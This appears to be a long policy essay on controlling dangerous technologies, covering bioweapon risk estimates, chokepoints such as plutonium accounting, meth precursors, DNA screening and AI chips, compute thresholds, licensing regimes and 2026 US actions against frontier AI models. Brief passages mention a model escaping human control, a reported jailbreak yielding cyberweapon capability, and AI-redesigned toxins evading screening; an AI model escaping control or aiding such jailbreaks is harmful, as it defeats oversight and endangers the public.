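For biological weapons, a ban on AI models could prevent at most the deaths that AI adds, however deadly the virus is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred people a decade try to make a pandemic virus, that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI, and that one success kills a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a decade. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in Hong and colleagues' central estimate, it adds 4,000 expected deaths a decade. At the top of their range it adds 16,200, and at the bottom it prevents 2,600.

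An advocate of a ban would therefore need a much larger trial with current models, in which participants carried out the whole process, including getting the materials, with a harmless virus. The advocate would also have to show that attackers could not use another equally helpful model, and that narrower measures such as screening requests would not remove most of the added risk. The deaths avoided would have to exceed the permanent losses from the ban. A ban on private possession of smallpox easily meets this last condition because private people gain nothing from holding the virus, but a general-purpose model has millions of lawful users.

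If the worry is a model that escapes human control, no such trial is possible, and the argument has to rely more on option value. A pause before a training run keeps every choice open, but its value depends on what people learn during it, and Cotra complains that the methods for learning what they need to know barely exist. A pause in which researchers developed those methods could be very useful. A long ban on training might slow them down, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models.

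While a developer holds the weights, it can repair or withdraw the model, so the case for a ban is weaker as long as those controls work. The option-value argument is strongest just before the weights are published, because a few months of testing might reveal a danger in time to keep the model private. After publication, new research cannot restore that choice, so option value gives no reason to punish people for holding a copy.

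## Chokepoints and precursor controls

A government may have good reasons to act before harm occurs and still have no affordable way to do it. It is often cheaper to watch what goes into making a thing than to search for the finished drug or the copied file, because at some stage almost everyone who wants to make it has to buy from the same few sellers. An input makes a good chokepoint if it passes five tests:

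- Few companies supply it, so officials can watch them all.
- Makers cannot easily replace it with something else.
- Officials can detect it in a factory or in transit.
- Suppliers can refuse it to one buyer and still sell it to others.
- Few innocent people need it.

Water has no substitute in many chemical processes, but it can't work as a chokepoint because it is available everywhere. Controlling an input that passes all five tests keeps both losses in Bystranowski and Mungan's formula low, namely enforcement costs and the burden on law-abiding people.

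### Making the seller responsible

Controls at a chokepoint fall mostly on sellers who mean no harm. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) used the term gatekeeper liability for rules that make a private party liable when it could have stopped a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The wider family of rules he discusses includes the liability of accountants and lawyers for their clients' frauds.

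Someone other than the wrongdoer is often best placed to prevent a wrong. For example, a fine can deter a chemical wholesaler even if nothing would deter the customer who uses its chemicals to make illegal drugs.

The same threat can make a gatekeeper too cautious. Suppose a wholesaler earns $20 on an order and faces a $50,000 fine if the order ends up in a drug laboratory. It loses money on average by selling to any customer with more than a 1-in-2,500 chance of being a criminal. If one customer in a thousand is a criminal and the wholesaler can't tell which, it will stop selling to everybody. A legislature can avoid this by punishing the wholesaler only for skipping required checks, such as asking for identification and keeping records.

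Gatekeepers can also be too lax. An auditor is paid by the companies whose books it checks, and a chemical dealer makes money on suspicious orders too. Even a dealer who refuses an order achieves little if the customer can buy from another, so gatekeeping works better when there are few suppliers.

### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from power stations and laboratories to make bombs. These countries may hold uranium and plutonium but must account for them. The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

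| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components from it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Less enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times are for a state that already has the factories, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They also determine how often inspectors need to visit. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into weapon parts. Plutonium metal therefore needs checking far more often than fresh fuel for an ordinary reactor.

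The counting itself works like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 60 kg, its books should show 80 kg. If measurement finds only 79 kg, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, the instruments may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it.

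Small measurement errors become serious in a big plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and samples. The IAEA glossary lists some ways a state might try to fool them, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspection is over.

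A bomb can be made with less nuclear material than the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is sometimes mistaken for the minimum. Moore (2025) makes this correction in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that number, it would need about twice as many inspections, and it is chronically short of money. So the threshold reflects what governments will pay for as well as the physics.

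Nuclear material does well on all five tests. Every nuclear bomb built so far has used enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and few plants can produce either. Both give off radiation that instruments can detect. Most innocent users are power companies, whose reactors generally run on uranium that would need much more enrichment for use in a bomb. Controls are weakest on material that a state never declares. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were checking its declared stocks. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider powers to look for hidden activity, but it binds only states that accept it.

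### Cold pills and methamphetamine

Addicts can make the stimulant methamphetamine in a caravan or a hotel room. Making its traditional precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, takes a complex industrial process that few companies run, so the precursors should be a good chokepoint. But pseudoephedrine is also a common ingredient in cold medicine, so millions of people want it for legitimate reasons.

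American law tightened in steps, and illegal drug makers adapted each time. A 1988 act regulated precursors sold as bulk powder but not as tablets, so they bought tablets. In April 1994 the Drug Enforcement Administration began to require records of ephedrine tablet sales. The DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* reports that drug makers changed precursors soon afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* (1996) describes their switch to pseudoephedrine pills, whose manufacturers did not have to record their customers. One family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine in less than a year.

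In mid-1995 the government shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors reaching American drug makers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50% and use among people under arrest by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

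The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests came close to theirs within eighteen. If admissions recovered at a steady rate, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a considerable gain from shutting two companies, but one round of closures could not make it last because other companies still made the chemicals.

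Between 2004 and 2006, a later round of laws in 35 states restricted pharmacy sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. The laws limited how much each customer could buy, and most also required identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states before and after their laws took effect, using the different starting dates to separate the effect of the laws from national trends.

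The number of laboratories police discovered fell by 36%, and domestic production capacity fell by about a quarter. But the rate of positive workplace drug tests didn't change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about 10%. Hospital drug tests, prices and arrests showed no clear effect either. Dobkin and colleagues think that methamphetamine from elsewhere, especially Mexico, filled the gap. Closing small laboratories still had some benefit, because they contaminate the houses they are in and sometimes explode.

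The economist Rocco d'Este reached a more favourable verdict in *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy*, estimating that the same laws cut crime by about 10% and linking this to a fall of 30–35% in meth use. The evidence on use is weaker because it relies heavily on national figures, which could have fallen for other reasons, whereas the crime estimate compares counties in states with and without the laws. Both studies could be partly right if the laws mainly affected heavy users who cooked their own drugs and rarely took a workplace drug test. However, some of those people should have appeared in the hospital data, which did not show a fall.

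In the wider research, it is also hard to separate a law's effect from other changes at the time. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve studies by James Cunningham's team, which generally found that precursor rules reduced purity and hospital admissions. He criticised the team for assuming too readily when a law should start to work, and for neglecting other explanations of sudden changes. He also noted that similar laws had quite different effects. An early editorial on this research, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, asked how large the benefits were compared with the costs. That question still matters because the rules also burden people who need decongestants.

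Controls can also change who makes the drug. In the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the market, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found more organised crime involvement after precursor regulation and no clear fall in non-fatal poisonings. Mexico banned most uses of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008, and Mexican producers switched to a process that starts from a different chemical. Methamphetamine precursors come from few suppliers, but producers can replace them and they have innocent uses.

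### Ordering DNA

A person who wanted a virus once had to get a sample of it. In 2002, researchers in New York State announced that they had built poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by mail. In 2018, a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Securing the two official smallpox repositories cannot stop someone from working from the virus's published genetic sequence, so control also depends partly on the companies that make DNA.

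A DNA synthesis company screens an order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. If the sequence matches, the company can ask for evidence of legitimate work or refuse the order. The company has to know the sequence to make the DNA, which gives it an advantage over a chemical dealer, who sees only that somebody wants a drum of solvent.

Nearly all customers for synthetic DNA are innocent, so a general restriction would badly hurt medical research. But very few of them need the genes of smallpox or a similarly dangerous organism. Screening restricts only those sequences, so it meets the test that a restriction should affect few innocent users.

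Synthetic DNA passes the test of having few suppliers less easily. Many leading companies screen orders through a voluntary industry group founded in 2009, but an attacker needs only one company that doesn't. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for its replacement. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, which moves the check from the DNA company to the maker of the machine.

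Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After a software update, the screening still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The designs existed only on a computer, so the study tested the software and not anyone's ability to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials to the novices in their trial, who would have faced screening as an extra hurdle if they had ordered their own.

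### The inputs to AI

Frontier AI developers need specialised chips, large data centres, training data, and skilled staff. These inputs differ greatly in how well they meet the five tests.

| Test | Advanced AI chips | Large data centres | Training data | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Fairly few | No | No |
| No easy replacement | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
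| Detectable | In large numbers | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Deniable to particular buyers | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Few innocent users | Only in large numbers | At the largest sizes | No | No |

Training data is a poor chokepoint because much of it comes from the public web, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Skilled people are scarce, but a government can't detain them for knowing how to train a model. It is mostly limited to measures such as refusing visas. Staff can also act as gatekeepers, as when Google gave up Project Maven, a US military contract, after its employees protested.

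Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the early case for controlling computing power instead. They judged that it is easy to detect and measure, can be withheld from particular users, and comes from a few suppliers. They rated data, algorithms, talent and the finished model, which is easy to copy, lower overall.

A few companies dominated the chip supply chain at the time. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print the finest circuits. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, used them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. By contrast, each dual-use good on the international list of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

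Large training runs use so many chips that they are hard to hide. Laws often set a threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. At the speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of that size would occupy about 43,000 chips for three months and cost roughly $520 million. A cluster half that size draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A state might still hide such a cluster underground or inside another industrial site.

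The four properties of computing power listed in "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" don't cover the effect of controls on innocent users, but the paper addresses this by recommending that governments ignore small amounts of computing. It estimates that AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Most buyers of even these chips have harmless plans, so an outright ban would mostly stop harmless uses. A rule that applies only to buyers who want tens of thousands of chips at once would affect few companies.

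Many developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are well placed to control access to them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers can already tell roughly what type of work a customer is doing and how much computing it has used, without reading its confidential data. The paper proposes that providers keep records, verify what customers report and help to enforce the rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI took initial steps toward this, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Providers that train their own models, such as Google and Amazon, would also be checking themselves.

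Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium but describe two ways the comparison fails. Chips are harder for customs officers to find because they don't give off radiation. And somebody who obtains a model's weights doesn't need chips to train it, whereas somebody who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States began barring sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The main aim of these controls is to keep a rival state behind rather than to prevent dangerous models, but they are the largest real test of chips as a chokepoint.

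Smugglers have got many chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for three of the 10²⁶ runs described above at the same time, if a single buyer had them all. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The width of the estimated range matters as much as its middle, because it means that officials don't know where the chips are.

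Buyers can also switch to weaker chips, as drug makers switched chemicals in response to the ephedrine rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits. The final training run cost about $5.6 million in chip time, not counting earlier research.

The US government has also changed its position on how strictly to limit chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a considerably stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Every such sale weakens the control, but a complete denial gives China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, as Sastry and colleagues warned.

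Chinese developers have stayed close enough to the frontier to publish models like Kimi K3. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* concludes that the controls still impose costs and delays, particularly on chipmaking equipment, but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It cites Chinese models' 41% share of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Downloads are weak evidence, because they reflect price and openness as well as ability, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. The conclusion is still plausible. A delay of some months is very useful for preparing for a danger but much less useful for preventing it.

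### Thresholds and caps

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Neither law forbids training above its threshold.

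Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to stop the development of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. He calls for hard caps on both the computing used to train AI and the computing used to run it. The caps would be enforced by law and by security features inside the chips, which he thinks is feasible because so few companies make the chips. Sastry and colleagues describe some possible mechanisms without endorsing them all, including physical limits on how many chips can work together and a requirement that several parties approve a risky run.

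In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, proposed a draft treaty with a much lower limit, prohibiting training above 10²⁴ operations. On the same assumptions, such a run needs about 430 H100 chips for three months, which a modest company or a well-funded university could manage. A cap this low would restrict many more innocent users, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

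A cap can fail if a dangerous model takes less computing than expected, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The table applies that pace to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, assuming the pace continues and chips stay the same.

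| Years later | Operations needed | H100 chips for three months | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | $520 million |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | $65 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 680 | $8 million |

A fixed threshold would still cover the largest new training runs, where a new dangerous ability is most likely to appear first. It would not cover later developers who could produce the same ability with less compute. To keep a particular ability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the threshold about eightfold every two years, until they were inspecting ordinary companies. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

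The pace is uncertain, and an estimate based on general performance may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. But one strong model, DeepSeek's V3, had already fallen below the legal thresholds. Outside estimates put its training at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

After the initial training, developers now improve a model with long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training rewards success. A law can count this computing, as SB 53 does. Computing at the moment of use is harder to deal with. A model can work on a question for hours, or a user can run many copies and pick the best answer, so a smaller model may match a larger one on some tasks. No training threshold covers that. Aguirre's cap on running models would, but companies that serve millions of ordinary users also need enormous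 amounts of computing, and from outside a data centre their work looks much like heavy computing on a few hard questions.

Developers can also avoid most of the cost through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere took an open-weight Chinese model and trained it further on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. Most of that ability came from the Chinese and Google models, but a rule that counts only the final developer's computing operations would treat the result as trivial.

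Lawmakers can try to close this gap. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The Stanford run cost a tiny fraction of that. A lower threshold would reach thousands of students and small firms who use the same technique to make cheap models for harmless purposes.

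The developer of the larger model is better placed than a chip supplier to notice someone collecting its outputs to train an imitation, as long as it hosts the model itself. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In Kraakman's terms, the developer is the gatekeeper, and its commercial interest in stopping imitators happens to match the public interest in slowing the spread of dangerous abilities. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can collect outputs on their own machine, and neither the developer nor a chip supplier is likely to notice.

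## Licences and permits between a ban and free possession

A control at a chokepoint seldom stops a trade altogether. A DNA company that screens its orders still fills nearly all of them and refuses only the few customers who can't explain what they want. Most law on dangerous things similarly lets some people hold them, on conditions that get stricter as the danger grows.

### From free possession to a total ban

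| Level of control | Example | What the holder must show |
|---|---|---|
| Free possession | Kitchen knives at home | Nothing |
| Registration | Chickens in England and Wales | Who they are and where the birds live |
| Permit | Handguns in Connecticut | Age, a clean record and a safety course |
| Licence with inspection | US power reactors | A safe design beforehand and safe running ever after |
| Closed list of holders | Dangerous pathogens in US laboratories | A secure laboratory and FBI clearance for each named person |
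| Total ban | Weapons that deliver germs | Nobody can qualify |

Plain registration requires people to report what they have, but they don't have to qualify to keep it. Since October 2024, anyone in England and Wales who keeps even one chicken has had to tell the government where it is kept, so that vets can find nearby flocks when bird flu breaks out. A permit requires applicants to qualify, usually only once. Connecticut's 1995 permit law required handgun buyers to pass a background check and complete at least eight hours of safety training, and it raised the minimum age from 18 to 21.

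Officials keep checking a licence holder after they grant the licence. A utility that wants to run a reactor has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission how the plant would withstand accidents, how guards would protect it and how people nearby would evacuate. Once the plant is running, the commission's inspectors work on site, and the commission can order a shutdown.

A scheme called registration can work as a licence. American doctors who prescribe opioids have to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The agency accepts them only if their state lets them practise, and it can cancel their registration. Drug manufacturers also need secure storage, records that inspectors can read and, for the most tightly controlled drugs, a yearly production quota.

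The US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens, called select agents, that includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. A laboratory that wants one needs federal approval, the FBI checks everyone who will have access, and officials must approve each transfer to another laboratory. In principle, the government always knows who has what, but in 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax spores, believing they were dead.

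Bans that sound total often have exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans all weapons designed to deliver germs, but it lets states keep the germs themselves for peaceful work such as making vaccines. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Both treaties therefore leave a few lawful holders, whom governments can supervise closely.

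### What a licence can do that a ban cannot

A ban treats everyone alike, whereas licensing is meant to separate dangerous people from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people apply to possess something and ten of them are dangerous. Each harmless holder gains a benefit worth 20 units of money. The licensing office charges no fee and spends 2 units on each application. It refuses seven of the ten dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. The net benefit to society depends on how much harm each dangerous holder does.

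| Harm per dangerous holder | Free possession | Licence | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18,800 | 16,510 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9,800 | 13,810 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −80,200 | −13,190 | 0 |

At a harm of 100, the licence's burdens outweigh the harm it prevents. It is the best choice when the harm is between about 430 and 5,600. Above that, a ban is better, because the three dangerous people who get licences do more damage than all the harmless holders gain. If the office caught 99% of dangerous applicants, the licence would beat a ban until the harm reached about 168,000. So the more accurately the office screens applicants, the greater the harm must be before a ban is better than a licence.

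The example assumes that everybody obeys the law. Someone who would buy the thing illegally does the same harm under a licence as under a ban, so counting such people adds equally to the harm of both and doesn't change which is better.

Licensing also deters some dangerous people before any official looks at them. A robber who applies for a handgun permit has to give the police his name and often his fingerprints, which is riskier for him than for a target shooter. And because harmless people can get a licence, a person who holds a dangerous item without one looks more suspicious than they would under a ban.

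Licensing requires people to give the regulator information that the remaining holders would hide under a ban, and the regulator can withhold approval until that information is good enough. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval and kept asking for better safety data until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Few American children were born with these defects, compared with thousands elsewhere.

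Reported information helps only if somebody acts on it. American drug companies had to report their opioid shipments to the DEA, so the agency had a record of about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012. Yearly shipments still grew by about half over that period.

A regulator can also deter a licence holder by threatening to revoke the licence. A judgment-proof firm may ignore a fine because it has too few assets to pay, but it can't ignore losing its permission to trade if it earns its living from the licensed activity.

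### Delay, error, capture and discretion

The most obvious drawback of licensing is delay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. After Congress required drug companies in 1962 to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe, the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from being spared useless ones. Defenders of the 1962 law usually cite thalidomide in reply, but Kelsey kept that drug off the American market under the older law.

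Regulators tend to refuse too much because the public rarely notices a mistaken refusal. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, newspapers report it and the regulator may lose their job. But when a regulator refuses a drug that would have saved people, the patients who die seldom know that the drug existed.

No test of licence applicants catches everyone. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial. A stricter check on applicants might have missed him, since he had been a respected researcher for decades.

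Licences can also protect the firms that already have them. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule get the regulation they want. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main American routes since its creation in 1938. Fixed compliance costs have a similar effect even without favouritism, because large firms can spread them over more sales.

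The last drawback arises when officials can refuse permits without a clear rule. For over a century, New York gave permits to carry a handgun only to people who could show a special need, and let licensing officers decide what counted. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2022 but accepted permit schemes with objective conditions, such as a background check and a training course. Lawmakers are most tempted to rely on discretion when a danger is new and nobody can yet write a good test.

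### Handgun permits in Connecticut and Missouri

Permits to buy handguns are among the few licences whose effect on deaths researchers have measured, because American states have adopted and repealed them at different times. Licensed dealers throughout the United States must run a federal background check on a buyer. If the FBI has not finished within three business days, the dealer may go ahead with the sale, which is how the man who murdered nine people in a Charleston church in 2015 got his gun. Where a permit is required, the buyer must first apply to the police or another authority, and the sale is unlawful until that authority approves, so a delay blocks the sale instead of allowing it.

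Connecticut adopted its permit law in 1995, and Missouri repealed a much older one in 2007. To estimate what would have happened without these changes, researchers built a "synthetic" version of each state, a weighted mixture of other states whose killings had followed the same path before the law changed. They attributed any later gap between the real state and the mixture to the law. As a placebo test, they ran the same calculation on states that had made no such change, because a gap that appeared there just as often would not have been evidence of the law's effect.

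*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, describes one that compared Connecticut with 39 states from 1984 to 2005 and linked the law to a 40% reduction in firearm homicides. That reduction was measured against synthetic Connecticut, not against the years before the law. A simpler before-and-after comparison with other states found a smaller reduction. A later study put Connecticut's reduction at 28% and found that firearm homicides in Missouri were 47% higher after the repeal than they would otherwise have been. It is hard to explain both the fall after adoption and the rise after repeal by any single national trend.

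This evidence comes from only two states, and other things changed in both. In 1999 Connecticut let police seize guns from people they thought dangerous, and the same review reports a study that attributed fewer killings there to the seizure law, in years that the permit study also covers. Missouri repealed its permit requirement in the same act that widened the right to use deadly force in a home or a car. Rhode Island also made up more than 70% of the original synthetic Connecticut, so anything unusual in that one small state could distort the Connecticut result.

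The research on suicide also gives reason for caution. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* compared suicides among young Missourians with those in a synthetic Missouri. Among young adults, suicides by means other than guns had already risen above the comparison in 2006, the year before the repeal. The repeal can't have caused that, so something else was probably making Missouri different.

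Data from more states would help, but few have changed their laws. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, which covers 2000 to 2016, includes only three that did: Missouri, Michigan and Maryland. Michigan dropped the permit for purchases from dealers. Maryland adopted a permit in 2013, which left only three years of data after the change.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covered the longer period from 1976 to 2022. It linked permit laws to 18.3% fewer firearm homicides and found no reduction from background checks without a permit. It also warns that the cause might run the other way, because states where killings are already falling may be more likely to adopt permits. If the difference between permits and plain checks is real, checking a buyer's record can't be what matters most. Having to go to the police may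 deter people who buy guns for others. The wait may also outlast a crisis, in which case delay, usually a drawback of licensing, would be part of the benefit.

RAND, the American research organisation, has graded the evidence on US gun laws since 2018, on a scale that runs from inconclusive through limited and moderate to supportive. The fifth edition of its review covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND (2026) reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides, but it still grades the evidence only "limited" for both total and firearm homicides, according to Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. The 2024 edition had already found limited evidence that permits reduce mass shootings, as The Trace (2024) reported. The evidence that background checks by dealers reduce firearm homicides is one grade higher, at moderate.

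County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*, from a programme at the University of Wisconsin, grades the evidence more generously than RAND does, calling it "strong". Part of its case is that states with permits have lower death rates than states without them, but that comparison can't separate the law's effect from other differences between the states. RAND's grade is safer. Permits probably save some lives, but nobody can say with confidence how many lives a state would save by adopting them.

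### The American controls of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to chosen partners. On 2 June President Trump responded to the new risk with Executive Order 14409. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the order gave government agencies 60 days to design secret tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, makes the final decision. Developers of covered models could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

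The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes oversight short of formal licensing. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the president had no statutory power to require permits.

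Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the government found a power it could use. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours.

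The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way past the model's refusals) that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

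CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. If so, either the reviews missed something serious or the order was a mistake. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and users began to get the models back on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). By then some foreign customers were considering models that American officials could not switch off.

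### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep goods and technical knowledge out of the wrong hands abroad. Officials can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and they had done so before to block chip sales to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. Nobody had applied these rules to an AI model before, and it is unclear what a company exports when it hosts one.

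The weights are the easiest case, since they are the technology itself. But they never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them reaches only staff who work with them directly. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. The order did not cover citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other, so this conclusion is overstated. Even so, the order could have kept out some of the people who would have fixed the fault.

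A model's answers can be exports too, because American law controls information needed to build certain weapons, whoever or whatever wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four American developers. Without any jailbreak, each model produced information that an expert thought the law would control, in at least one category of weaponry. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. On the article's view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who may use the model, and being tricked by a user is not a complete defence. But the Commerce letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

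The government must therefore show that access itself is an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it can. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet the order covered every foreigner. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

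Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse-engineering a program's source code. Export law doesn't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release of its source code, even though reverse-engineering is possible. This seems to be the right reading of the rules, but it may understate the danger, because distillation has become cheap. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

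### Licensing in practice

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do this. It had good reason to agree, because the administration had just shut off Anthropic's best product with a letter. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that requests like the one to OpenAI amount to licensing. A company that waits for this kind of approval is in much the same position as one that waits for a licence.

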